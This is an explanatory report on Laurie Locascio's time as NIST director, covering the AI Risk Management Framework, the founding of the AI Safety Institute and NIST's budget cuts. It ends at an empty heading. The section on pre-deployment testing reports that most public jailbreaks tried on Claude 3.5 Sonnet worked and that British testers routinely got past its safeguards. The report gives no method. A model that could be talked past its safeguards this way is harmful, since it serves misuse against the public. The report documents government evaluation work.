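# Laurie Locascio as director of NIST, 2022 to 2024, and the growth of the agency's work on AI

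## What did Locascio take charge of in 2022, and what can a NIST director do?

Laurie Locascio is an American biomedical engineer who directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, from April 2022 to the end of December 2024. During those years NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and began to house the US AI Safety Institute, which was set up to test advanced AI models. President Biden gave the agency many more AI tasks in an executive order of October 2023. Since January 2025 Locascio has led the American National Standards Institute, the private non-profit that coordinates voluntary standards in the United States. Other people made many of the decisions behind NIST's AI work, because the director runs a laboratory and has almost no authority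 outside it.

### A laboratory without enforcement powers

Congress founded NIST in 1901, when the country's measurement infrastructure lagged behind that of other nations. Under Title 15 of the U.S. Code, it is still a "science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory" inside the Department of Commerce. Its staff keep the national standards of measurement, sell the reference materials that other laboratories use to check their chemical analyses, and develop ways to test materials, machines and computer systems. Its work is so varied that when the House Science Committee questioned Locascio on 10 May 2023, members asked about street drugs, methane from abandoned wells, hurricane damage and childcare at chip factories as well as AI.

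A standard is an agreed specification of how to make, measure or test something. Most American standards come from private bodies in which companies, academics and officials negotiate until they reach consensus. NIST sends experts to these negotiations and supplies the measurement science. It also publishes its own guidelines and frameworks, including the AI RMF, that are looser than standards. A House task force on AI concluded in 2024 that the framework "is not a standards document" because it sets only a theoretical baseline, FedScoop reported.

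Locascio described the limits of the agency's role at the May 2023 hearing, recorded in the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Budget Proposal* (2024). Representative Rich McCormick of Georgia asked her about login.gov, a sign-on service that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs for other federal agencies. GSA's inspector general had found that GSA misled those agencies by not telling them that login.gov did not meet a NIST guideline on proving identity. McCormick asked whether NIST was doing anything about it beyond writing guidelines. Locascio told him, "We don't audit other agencies," and a little later, "we don't do the compliance piece".

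NIST has no more power to enforce its guidance on AI than its guidance on digital identity. Under the AI section of the U.S. Code, the risk framework may not "prescribe or otherwise require" the use of specific information or communications products. In the matching provision on cyber risks to critical infrastructure, Congress also barred government agencies from using information a company shares with NIST to regulate that company. A power company can therefore describe its weak points to NIST without giving evidence to a regulator, which presumably makes it more willing to talk.

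The director can issue regulations in limited cases. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2016), an order delegating powers from the Commerce Secretary to the director, allows regulations when they are needed to carry out the delegated functions. Those functions include the safety marking of toy guns and the ownership of inventions made with federal money, but not AI.

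### How voluntary guidance gains force

Companies can adopt NIST's guidance voluntarily. The usual example is its Cybersecurity Framework, which no law obliges a private firm to follow. At the May 2023 hearing, Representative Deborah Ross said that some companies use it as their domestic baseline, and Locascio said that 7,000 people had signed up for the first meeting on its revision. There is less evidence that companies follow NIST's AI guidance. Bhavin Shah, chief executive of the AI company Moveworks, told a House Oversight Committee hearing that his firm follows many of NIST's AI recommendations, according to News From The States. In May 2023, four months after the AI RMF came out, Locascio told one member that industry had already adopted the framework, but later told another that she did not know how far industry or federal agencies had done so.

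Buyers can also demand that a service meet a NIST guideline. The guideline for identity services mattered in the case of login.gov because the agencies buying the service from GSA had made meeting it a condition. By McCormick's account, GSA charged them more than $10 million for security it never provided. An inspector general found that the service did not meet the guideline.

The third route is through law. NIST investigates building collapses and storm damage, and its findings go into model building codes. When state and local governments enact those codes, builders have to obey rules that began as NIST recommendations.

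With each of these routes, someone other than NIST makes the decision that gives the guidance its force. In the same hearing, Representative Ted Lieu asked Locascio why the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) was drafting its own rules for federal use of AI when it could tell every agency to adopt NIST's framework. "I can't speak for OMB," she replied, adding that OMB had asked for NIST's input.

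### What the director controls

By law, the director reports directly to the Commerce Secretary and has "general supervision" of NIST, its equipment and its functions. The same part of the U.S. Code gives the Secretary the power to appoint staff. In practice, the director holds much of that power, because the 2016 order delegates the Secretary's functions under NIST's chapter of the Code to the director, subject to the Secretary's policies and directives. Three associate directors report to the director and oversee the laboratories, services to industry, and management, respectively. An August 2022 law also gave the director a five-year authority to appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal rules on hiring and pay.

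The director also has latitude over what NIST studies. Under the AI section of the Code, NIST "shall" develop the risk framework, but its director "may" pursue research on auditing methods, resistance to adversarial attacks and documentation of AI models, as well as testbeds for finding out how AI systems fail. The optional research also includes anything else the director deems critical to trustworthy AI. A director who wanted to do more on AI could easily have found the legal authority, but would still have needed the money.

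The director also speaks publicly for the agency, a role shared with the administration. Locascio presented the President's budget request to the House committee in 2023 and was bound to defend it. When she told members that a particular sum was essential, she was primarily stating the administration's position. She may well have agreed with it, but budget testimony is weak evidence of what a director would have requested if free to choose.

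The President nominates the NIST director, can dismiss them, and can add to the agency's work by executive order. Biden had already added to it in May 2021 with an order on cybersecurity. That autumn, Senator Kyrsten Sinema asked Locascio what difficulties the new assignments posed. Locascio answered in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Questions for the Record from Chair Maria Cantwell to Dr. Locascio* (2021) that NIST had to carry them out while continuing the research that would lead to later standards, and that "we must not get behind". NIST would face the same difficulty with AI.

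Congress writes NIST's statute, approves its funding and confirms its director. The Secretary of Commerce can intervene in individual programmes, as Locascio's successors found. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Maria Cantwell complained in 2026 that Secretary Howard Lutnick had abruptly stopped funding centres in NIST's Manufacturing Extension Partnership and had forced layoffs there. The partnership is a network that advises small manufacturers.

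### Career and confirmation

Locascio joined NIST in 1986 as a research biomedical engineer and stayed for 31 years. She rose to head its Material Measurement Laboratory and to serve as acting associate director for laboratory programmes, the agency's second-ranking post. While there, she also earned a doctorate in toxicology and 12 patents, and launched a company. In 2017 she moved to the University of Maryland, where she became vice president for research at both the College Park and Baltimore campuses.

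Locascio's fields were bioengineering and analytical chemistry, not AI. When Representative Jim Baird asked her in 2023 how accurate ChatGPT was, she said she could not speak to that and talked about the quality of training data.

Biden nominated Locascio on 16 July 2021. James Olthoff had been NIST's acting director since that January and remained in the role for another nine months. The Senate Commerce Committee held its hearing on 20 October 2021. Its senior Republican, Roger Wicker, later praised her "impressive credentials" before the committee voted to approve her, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Senate Commerce approves Locascio for NIST director*. The full Senate confirmed her on 7 April 2022, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo swore her in on 19 April.

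AI was a small part of Locascio's case for the job. Her opening remarks to the senators, *Statement of Laurie E. Locascio, Ph.D* (Locascio, 2021), focused on manufacturing and on the Appalachian town where she grew up, which lost its factories in the 1980s. She mentioned AI once, in a list with bioscience and quantum computing. She said more about it under questioning. "The industry can't progress forward anymore unless we develop trust in AI," she told the committee, as MeriTalk reported, and she described the coming risk framework as the way to build that trust.

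Senator Amy Klobuchar followed up in writing, asking how Locascio would lead NIST in developing standards that made AI transparent and accountable to consumers. Locascio replied that wider use of AI, from banking to medicine, depended on confidence that the systems were "secure, explainable, and unbiased". She pointed to the framework and promised to connect NIST's AI experts with their counterparts in standards bodies and foreign governments. Her answer included no proposal to test particular companies' models and no mention of catastrophic risks.

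In written answers to Cantwell and Sinema, Locascio said her "top priority" was the people, processes and partnerships needed to carry out the semiconductor legislation then before Congress. She took AI seriously when senators raised it, but she expected the job to be mostly about chips.

### NIST's AI work before 2022

By 2022 NIST had been testing what people now call AI for 35 years. It has coordinated evaluations of speech transcription since 1987, in which developers run their systems on the same data and the organisers score the output, so that error rates are comparable. Three rounds of face recognition tests under a programme called FERET, in 1994, 1995 and 1996, helped bring that technology from its infancy to working prototypes. Face Recognition Vendor Tests in 2000 and 2002 then measured commercial systems, which NIST says was meant to help government and law enforcement agencies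 decide where and how to use the technology. The tests informed buyers and showed researchers what still needed work, but NIST did not use them to license anything.

Judging whether an AI system is trustworthy is a broader task than measuring its errors in recognising words or faces. Congress asked NIST for this broader work in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence authorisation. The Act required NIST to support technical standards for trustworthy AI and ways of testing for bias. It also gave the director two years to work with other public and private organisations on a voluntary risk management framework. The framework had to include common definitions of properties such as explainability, safety, privacy, robustness and fairness, and methods for assessing a system and reducing its risks.

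Locascio inherited the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). Congress had ordered it and set the deadline, and NIST had collected comments from industry and the public before her confirmation hearing. When she took office, a little over eight months remained before the deadline.

### The budget, and the size of the CHIPS program

The Act also authorised sums for NIST's AI work, rising from $64 million in fiscal year (FY) 2021 to $93.7 million in FY 2025. An authorisation permits Congress to provide money but does not itself provide any. Funding is decided separately each year. The President sends Congress a budget request for the coming fiscal year, which runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named after the year in which it ends. Congress then passes an appropriation, which may be larger or smaller than the request and sets the amount the agency receives.

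NIST's funding comes in separate accounts. The most important for AI is Scientific and Technical Research and Services, which pays for the laboratories. For FY 2024 the President requested $995 million for this account, $262.1 million for the construction and repair of NIST's buildings, and $374.9 million for the manufacturing programmes. The requests totalled about $1.6 billion, somewhat above the agency's usual $1 billion to $1.5 billion in those years.

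The CHIPS and Science Act became law on 9 August 2022, less than four months after Locascio took office, and gave the Commerce Department $50 billion to revive American semiconductor manufacturing and research. The office that runs the manufacturing subsidies became part of NIST. The $50 billion was about thirty times NIST's entire FY 2024 budget request and fifty times the request for its research account. Frank Lucas, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, called it "quite the bump" for an agency whose budget had been under $1 billion five years earlier.

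About $11 billion of the total was for research and development, and most of the rest was for subsidies to companies building plants in the United States. By May 2023 more than 200 companies and groups had sent statements of interest, and Locascio told the committee that the government would negotiate each award separately and was hiring many people to do it. Congress had approved this money for semiconductors, so a director short of funds for AI evaluation could not use it for that work.

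## What did she say the AI framework and the AI Safety Institute were for?

Locascio defended both the AI RMF and the AI Safety Institute with the argument she had made to senators in 2021, that AI will spread only if people trust it. Organisations apply the framework to their own systems, while the institute's own staff tested the most advanced models, mostly for abilities that could threaten national security.

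### How the framework works

The AI RMF has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a bank wants a model to score loan applications. Under "govern", it decides who is responsible for the model, how much error it will accept and who can switch the model off. Under "map", it writes down what the model is for, which past loans it was trained on and whom it could harm. Applicants from districts where the bank used to lend little might get unfairly low scores.

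Under "measure", the bank tests for that. It might find that the model turns down 12% of creditworthy applicants from those districts and 6% of those from elsewhere. Under "manage", the bank acts on the finding. It can retrain the model, send doubtful refusals to a loan officer or drop the model. It then keeps measuring, because applicants and the economy change.

The framework has no pass mark. NIST does not tell the bank whether a gap of six percentage points is tolerable, so the bank must decide that within the limits of lending law. Two banks could follow the framework and reach different decisions about the same model.

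Work on the framework began before Locascio arrived, but she had to defend the result in Congress. NIST developed it through requests for information, public drafts and workshops, according to her written testimony to the House Science Committee. Elham Tabassi, a NIST scientist, "spearheaded" the work, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, noted that Tabassi's team had been only "a handful of staff".

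### The case she made in May 2023

At the hearing of 10 May 2023, Locascio called the framework "pro-innovation" and said it also promoted responsible use. She linked the two in her written testimony, saying that American businesses needed confidence in AI systems before they could take full advantage of them. Locascio (2024) wrote in *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond* that "if new technologies are not trusted, they are not adopted," and that a country that does not adopt them loses its lead. She gave no figures for this. The argument is reasonable for banks and hospitals, which have a lot to lose from a bad system, but probably weaker for consumers trying a free chatbot.

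Representative Jennifer McClellan asked Locascio about algorithms that worsen social inequality. Locascio answered that the framework covers technical properties such as accuracy, but also "the human at the end" and whether a system is biased, fair and safe. She said this made it very different from anything else NIST, a measurement laboratory, had produced.

Her other argument was about foreign rivals. When Representative Bill Posey asked what would happen if China outpaced the United States in writing AI standards, Locascio called the matter "truly existential" and asked, "do we want autocratic societies to be instilling their values" in the global standard for AI? She wanted the United States and like-minded countries to lead, but she did not want China to leave the international standards bodies, because separate Chinese standards would split the world market and create trade barriers.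 She thought American values should prevail through open negotiation that included China.

The framework was one way to do that. Representative Tom Kean asked how the United States should respond to the European Union's AI Act, a proposed law that would bind companies. Locascio said NIST was discussing the framework with European officials and hoped people everywhere would adopt its approach to responsible AI. NIST later published documents matching the framework to Singapore's AI testing scheme and Japan's AI guidance, while the EU went ahead with its binding rules.

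### Doubts about the framework

Lucas, the committee's chairman, suspected that the administration was giving companies two sets of instructions. In October 2022 the White House science office had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding list of protections the public should expect from automated systems. Lucas and James Comer, who chaired the House Oversight Committee, wrote to the White House in January 2023 about discrepancies between the blueprint and NIST's framework. At the hearing Lucas asked Locascio whether she had raised concerns about the discrepancies.

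Locascio did not say whether she had. She told Lucas that NIST and the White House had discussed compatibility throughout, and offered to send him a crosswalk, a table matching the contents of the two documents. She also described the framework as "a very different document", concerned with measuring and managing risk. Lucas's worry was closer to whether companies following different documents would make the same choices, which a crosswalk cannot show even if the documents cover the same topics.

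Lofgren had the opposite concern. She praised the framework but feared that, with AI moving so fast, voluntary guardrails would be "too little too late". She said this in her opening statement and spent her question time on chip workers' exposure to toxic chemicals and on patents, so Locascio never answered her concern directly. Locascio came closest when Representative Brian Babin asked how NIST would get the framework into real use. She described an online resource centre and worked examples for particular industries. Those would make the guidance easier to follow, but they didn't address Lofgren's doubt about companies that choose not to follow it.

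In response to Lieu, Locascio admitted that she did not know how widely federal agencies had adopted the framework. She added that many people were considering it and that the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, had recommended wider adoption. Her answer is understandable so soon after publication, but the framework's value depended on people using it.

### Generative AI and the executive order

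OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, two months after NIST published the framework, and members wanted to know what NIST would do about generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound). Locascio told Representative Suzanne Bonamici that NIST would set up a public working group on the risks. She told Lieu that NIST would apply the existing framework rather than write a new one.

NIST kept that promise. It opened the working group in June 2023, issued a draft in April 2024 and published the final version that July. The document is a "profile", NIST's term for a version of the framework adapted to one kind of system or use. It covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, including confidently stated falsehoods and easier access to information about weapons, and suggests actions for each risk under the framework's four functions.

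By then the profile was no longer just Locascio's plan. President Biden's AI executive order of 30 October 2023 had made it an obligation with a deadline, alongside many others. Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*, listed NIST's tasks under the order, with due dates from June 2024 to January 2025. NIST had to:

- write secure software practices for generative AI and for "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for powerful general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security
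- start work on benchmarks for evaluating and auditing what AI systems can do, and provide places to test them
- publish guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave
- report on ways to label and detect AI-made content, then issue guidance
- judge how well differential privacy works, a technique that adds noise to data to hide individuals
- begin talks with companies that make DNA to order, which a malicious customer could misuse
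- plan how the United States would promote AI standards abroad.

Locascio told Lucas in May 2024 that NIST was "on target to meet all" of the deadlines, FedScoop reported in *NIST would 'have to consider' workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024). That October, in *Intersections of AI Work at NIST*, Locascio (2024) counted five products as delivered: the generative AI profile, the software practices, the plan for standards abroad, guidelines on preventing misuse of dual-use models, and Dioptra, free software for testing how models respond to attacks. The misuse guidelines were still a draft, as she acknowledged on another slide. NIST still produced a lot of guidance in a year when Congress had cut its budget.

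### Founding the AI Safety Institute

Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. Raimondo, not Locascio, chose its leaders. In February 2024 she named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had helped write the order, as director, and Tabassi as chief technology officer. In April she added five more people, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. They included Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep future AI in line with human interests. As head of AI safety, he would design and run tests of the most advanced ("frontier") models for "capabilities of national security concern".

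Locascio welcomed both sets of appointments in the department's press releases. Each time, she said the new leaders would help develop the "measurement science" behind safe and trustworthy AI, which placed the institute within NIST's traditional work. The department did not say what part, if any, she played in choosing them.

NIST also assembled a consortium of outside organisations to help write guidelines. By June 2024 it had more than 280 members, including companies, universities and civil society groups, with working groups on generative AI, AI-made content, capability tests, red-teaming, and safety and security. Kelly presented the institute's plan that month alongside Tabassi. The institute would test frontier models, write guidance and do research, starting with capabilities that could threaten national security. Kelly extended Locascio's reasoning by a step, arguing that safety leads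 to trust, trust to adoption, and adoption to faster innovation.

### Objections to the institute

Locascio received the first formal complaint about the institute on 14 December 2023, before it had a director. Leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to her about the institute's plans to fund outside research. They objected that NIST had not publicly announced the awards or explained how it would choose the recipients. They also thought that much AI safety research rested on weak evidence, and they wanted NIST to hold it to the same standards as other federally funded science.

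A NIST spokesperson replied that the agency was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions, according to Techno Artists News' *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), a repost of a news story. The spokesperson would not say whether NIST officials had told committee staff in November that they planned to work with RAND, a research organisation. A competition would resolve the complaint about secrecy. The complaint about evidence was harder to resolve, because NIST had taken on measuring AI safety before researchers had agreed on how to do it.

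Lucas returned to the subject at the hearing on 22 May 2024, saying that the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right" (OK Energy Today, *Rep. Lucas cautions against rushing AI research*, 2024). The institute had published its vision paper, a statement of its mission and goals, the day before. Lucas then asked in writing why the paper had not come sooner. NIST (2024) answered that Kelly had needed the three months since her appointment to hire a team and consult widely. This explains only half the delay, because Raimondo had taken three months to appoint her.

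At the same hearing, Representative Valerie Foushee said she saw "ambiguities in the scope and direction" of the institute's work and worried that it would concentrate on threats to human existence at the expense of "concrete tangible harms confronting us right now". Locascio replied that the institute would focus on "safety science", work with other countries and test large language models, and promised that everything it did would be "science based".

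Foushee had asked about subject matter, but Locascio answered about method. Researchers can study both biased hiring software and a model's knowledge of viruses scientifically, so a promise of rigour does not settle how much of a small staff's time should go to each. NIST's written answers after the hearing were a little more specific, listing "harm to individuals and communities" among the areas for testing, along with cyber operations and chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

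### Testing Claude and o1

The institute needed access to unreleased models, and no law required companies to provide it. On 29 August 2024, the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company would let the institute examine major new models before and after public release, and the institute would work with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, welcomed the arrangement and called third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem".

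The two institutes published their first joint results on 19 November, in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. A second set followed on 18 December, in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Staff asked both models questions with known answers, gave them tasks to carry out with software tools, and had scientists watch them work. They then compared each model's scores with those of similar models.

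| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level cybersecurity tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

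On the machine-learning test, 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant the most that humans had achieved.

Most of the gaps are small. On the American cybersecurity test, Sonnet solved 13 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. The clearest difference was that o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. The two rounds are hard to compare. Sonnet scored 57% at improving machine-learning models in November. In December the best comparison score was 49%, although NIST listed the same Sonnet among the comparison models. The version of o1 that the institutes received also had trouble using tools, and testers had to adapt their set-up to help it recover from errors.

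In biology, only the American results are public. On multiple-choice questions about research tasks, Sonnet scored about the same as the comparison models and usually well below human experts. It improved when testers gave it specialist biology software, and sometimes beat the experts. Tools also helped o1, especially with DNA and protein sequences. Testing the model without tools would therefore have underestimated what a user with the right software could do.

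The most worrying result was that most of the publicly available jailbreaks American testers tried on Sonnet worked. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The British team also routinely got past Sonnet's safeguards. NIST pointed out that other models had the same weakness and that developers have other ways to prevent misuse. It published no safeguard results for o1.

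NIST called the findings preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources. Both companies received them before releasing their models, but the public saw them about four weeks after Sonnet's release and two weeks after o1's. NIST did not report whether either company changed anything in response. The tests showed that a government team could get access to unreleased models and find weaknesses in them. Specialists at the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and other agencies helped with o1. That autumn the American and British institutes also ran a trial with Singapore on Meta's Llama 3.1. They chose some benchmarks that models had largely mastered because, NIST explained, the aim was to learn how to test jointly rather than to produce new results.

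### Where the institute fitted

None of the published tests dealt with the harms Foushee had in mind. A presentation Locascio gave on 29 October 2024 partly explains why. She described three "pillars" of NIST's AI work. One was the institute, which was responsible for the risks of advanced models. Another was the AI Innovation Lab, which handled the AI RMF, general research on trustworthy AI and a programme for assessing AI's risks and impacts. The third was the use of AI in NIST's own measurement work, for instance to discover new materials. On this account, present-day harms such as bias belonged mainly to the lab, so Foushee was largely right about the institute's priorities but less so about NIST as a whole.

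Biden had just given the institute more security work. A national security memorandum issued that month made it the government's main contact with companies for testing frontier models and required it to coordinate with other agencies on classified tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The institute also had 180 days, until April 2025, to test at least two frontier models before their release. Biden's term ended three months before that deadline.

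## Did NIST have the money, staff and buildings for its AI work?

Congress provided almost no new money for the AI tasks that NIST took on in 2023 and 2024. NIST could afford to write guidance and run trial tests of AI models, but not to do the regular testing that the administration wanted from the AI Safety Institute. It funded the institute with money from its other research.

### The extra $5 million

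The President's request for FY 2024 included $68.7 million for new research programmes at NIST, of which $20 million was for cybersecurity and privacy and $5 million was for AI. At a House Science Committee hearing on 10 May 2023, Representative Suzanne Bonamici contrasted the two sums and asked Locascio what message the $5 million for AI sent, given the "alarm bells in the industry".

Locascio replied that NIST's AI resources would be "very, very tightly focused" on advancing the AI RMF and on the risks of generative AI, but she did not answer the question. Later in the hearing, Representative Ted Lieu asked directly whether NIST had "the resources and budget" to deal with the growing use and development of AI. Locascio again described how NIST would spend the money, without saying whether it was enough.

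Locascio had to defend the budget request, but she spoke much more freely about cuts. When Representative Haley Stevens asked about a Republican proposal to reduce NIST's budget by 22%, Locascio called it "a dire outlook" and cited an Australian think tank's finding that China led in 37 of 44 leading technologies. It is hard to tell from this whether she had wanted more than $5 million for AI.

### What Congress granted for FY 2024

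Congress settled the FY 2024 budget only about halfway through the year. NIST's *President's FY 2024 Budget Request To Congress* totaled $1,632.0 million, and Congress granted $1,460.0 million. Lofgren (2024), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement for Hearing on NIST's Priorities*, called the amount granted a "devastating 10 percent cut" from the year before. In written answers after the hearing, NIST put the loss to its research at $33 million, or less than 4%.

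Both figures are right. They differ because of earmarks, money that members of Congress direct to particular outside projects. This money passes through NIST's accounts, but NIST cannot spend it on its own work. The table shows earmarks separately and is based on Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2024), a presentation by a NIST official, and NIST's *FY 2025*, a summary of the following year's request.

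| $ million | FY 2023 granted | FY 2024 granted | FY 2025 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's own research | 890.5 | 857.2 | 975.0 |
| Earmarks in the research account | 62.5 | 222.8 | 0 |
| NIST's own buildings | 130.0 | 87.8 | 311.5 |
| Earmarks for construction elsewhere | 332.3 | 80.2 | 0 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 |
| **Total** | **1,627.3** | **1,460.0** | **1,498.5** |

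NIST's total funding fell by $167.3 million in FY 2024, mainly because Congress earmarked $252.1 million less for construction outside NIST. Excluding earmarks, NIST lost $75.5 million, or about 6%, with $33.3 million cut from research and $42.2 million from building upkeep. Lofgren's 10% therefore overstates the cut to NIST itself. The total for the research account is even more misleading, because it rose from $953 million to $1,080 million while NIST's own research budget shrank.

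The cut to research reversed less than half of the increase Congress had granted the year before. It still hurt, partly because costs were rising. NIST estimated that it would need $26 million to cover a year's inflation in the research account, so even a flat budget would have meant doing less research.

By the time Congress acted, NIST had already committed much of the year's money, so it had to find the savings in what remained, mostly grants, contracts and travel. It also planned to hold 16 areas at their FY 2023 funding, including quantum science, cybersecurity, forensic science and graphene research, in line with the appropriations bill and accompanying statements. The savings therefore had to come from a small part of the budget.

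Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the AI Safety Institute but did not add that money to the agency's budget. Szakal explained that the $10 million would come out of the $857 million NIST had for all its research.

### "Into the bone"

Locascio returned to the House committee on 22 May 2024. She said that NIST was spending $6 million on the institute, about 0.7% of its research budget, and that it would be "very, very tough" to continue without more money, FedScoop reported. NIST had stopped hiring and paused new work on standards for electric vehicles and for clinical and biological measurements. It had also let go students and postdoctoral researchers in those fields, according to Axios (2024). The hiring freeze evidently had exceptions, since the institute had gained five new leaders the month before.

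Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee wanted to cut NIST's funding by another 6% in FY 2025. Lofgren asked whether staff would lose their jobs as a result. "We will have to consider that," Locascio replied. She said NIST was proud of being lean, but reductions this deep "cut into the bone".

At the same hearing she told Lucas that NIST would meet all its deadlines under the AI executive order. This raised the question of why the agency needed several times as much money. Locascio said the order was only part of the job. "So much more is asked of us," she said, and "we can do more with more".

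Her reply is persuasive. Most of the order's deadlines were for documents and plans, which a small team can produce if it works hard and borrows colleagues. Testing powerful models before each release is a continuing job that needs specialists, computers and test environments. In its written answers, NIST described the institute's testing as a pilot that more money would turn into "a reliable apparatus". The tests of Claude and o1 that autumn also support her, because the testers were short of time and resources.

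NIST stopped or shrank other work to keep its AI work on schedule. Nextgov's *NIST’s emerging tech work will be ‘very difficult’ without sustained funding* (2024) reported that Locascio wanted separate money for the institute so that it would not draw resources from the rest of NIST's AI research, including help for organisations using the AI RMF.

### The request for FY 2025

Lucas asked Locascio in writing why the institute needed $50 million. NIST replied that the money was for AI work more broadly, with $40.1 million going to the institute and $9.9 million to the laboratories. To justify the sum, it cited the billions that companies and foreign governments were putting into advanced models, and said that the US government had to be able to recruit experts and build its own tests.

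The institute's share would have been nearly seven times the $6 million that NIST was spending on it in May 2024, but only about 4% of the $975 million that the President requested for the research account.

The size of the increase is less clear. NIST gave it as $41.7 million in the written answers, while Axios reported $47.5 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) formally requested $47.7 million, and NIST repeated that number in later summaries, so it is the best figure to use. Axios's number is probably a small error. The $41.7 million differs from the official figure by a single digit and may be a typing error, though it could also be measured from a different baseline. If $41.7 million is correct, NIST was already spending $8.3 million on the work that the $50 million would cover.

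The $50 million was only part of NIST's AI budget. Under the submission, the whole AI programme would grow from $35.0 million and 28 posts to $82.7 million and 72 posts. The 28 posts were about 1% of the roughly 2,800 in NIST's research account. The $82.7 million was still less than the $93.7 million Congress had authorised for that year.

NIST planned to spend only about $5.7 million of the increase on pay and benefits in the first year. More than half, $27.5 million, would go to research contracts and grants. The 44 new posts included 14 computer scientists, 12 IT specialists and 10 social scientists. NIST budgeted $163,796 a year for each of the most senior computer scientists, so it would have struggled to outbid an AI company for them.

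NIST also estimated that with the increase it would evaluate three benchmarks on new AI testbeds in 2025, rising to 12 in 2029, and that without the increase it would evaluate none in any of those years. Agencies choose such measures to support their requests, and a forecast of zero for five years looks like bargaining. NIST moved money to the institute, and it could presumably have moved some to testbeds if it had wanted them badly enough.

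The AI increase was the largest item of new spending in the research account, but it accounts for less than half of the rise from $857 million to $975 million. NIST had prepared the request before Congress settled the FY 2024 budget, so the request started from the higher FY 2023 level. About $33 million of the rise would have reversed the FY 2024 cut. Another $26 million was for inflation and $13.9 million was for quantum science, while savings elsewhere offset about $3 million.

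The same timing explains why Nextgov described the total request of $1,498.5 million as a decrease of nearly 8%. The request was that much below the stopgap funding level in place when NIST wrote it, but 2.6% above the budget that Congress then passed.

### What NIST received

Before the May 2024 hearing, a group of senators wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee to ask for more money for NIST's AI work. Congress did not provide it. FY 2025 began in October 2024 without a full-year budget. Locascio had left by the time Congress passed one, a continuing resolution that kept NIST's research funding at $857 million, $118 million below the request. NIST planned to use $18 million of the $857 million for AI and quantum science together. The President had requested $61.6 million more for those two fields than NIST was already spending on them.

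In July 2024 the institute received money from outside its normal budget, through an award from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal agencies' technology. Nihill and Alder (2024), in *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*, reported that the Commerce and Energy departments received $13.8 million between them. Even if the institute had received all of it, the award would have covered about a third of the $40.1 million request, and only for one year.

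Some of NIST's laboratories also had money from the CHIPS program. NIST expected to spend $152 million of CHIPS funds on research in FY 2024, in addition to its regular research account. That was more than four times its AI budget, but Congress had provided the money for semiconductors.

### What NIST cut

The programs that lost NIST funding included the Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence, a group of universities led by Iowa State that studies how far courts can rely on forensic methods. NIST had funded it for nine years and had planned a tenth, at $3.8 million, but cancelled that final year just as the centre was preparing to give its tools to working forensic examiners. NIST told Representative Valerie Foushee that the decision was "solely due to budgetary reductions" and had nothing to do with the centre's performance.

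Foushee asked how NIST had chosen what to cut. NIST answered that it had looked for uncommitted money while protecting the fields that Congress had named as priorities, including "critical and emerging technologies". It cut $12.3 million from grants and similar awards, most of it uncommitted. The forensic centre's final year would have cost less than two-thirds of what NIST was spending on the AI Safety Institute. Both drew on the same research budget, so NIST was in effect choosing between them, although it never described the decision that way.

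The backlog in the National Vulnerability Database was a more public problem. The database is a catalogue of known software security flaws, which companies and governments around the world use to decide what to fix. NIST's staff add information to each entry, including how serious the flaw is. NIST scaled this work back in February 2024, and by May more than 6,000 flaws were waiting to be analysed. Lofgren told the committee, "We don't know how harmful they are."

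Lofgren blamed the backlog on budget cuts and Congress's repeated use of stopgap budgets. There is no evidence that the AI work caused it. NIST responded by hiring a contractor and making up to $8.5 million a year available for the database, and said it was confident of returning to its earlier pace.

That money also came out of the reduced research budget, so NIST had to cut other cybersecurity work. It did less testing of federal employees' identity cards, put limits on grants to universities and sent fewer people to meetings of standards bodies. Sending fewer people was hard to reconcile with Locascio's argument for American leadership in those bodies.

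### The buildings

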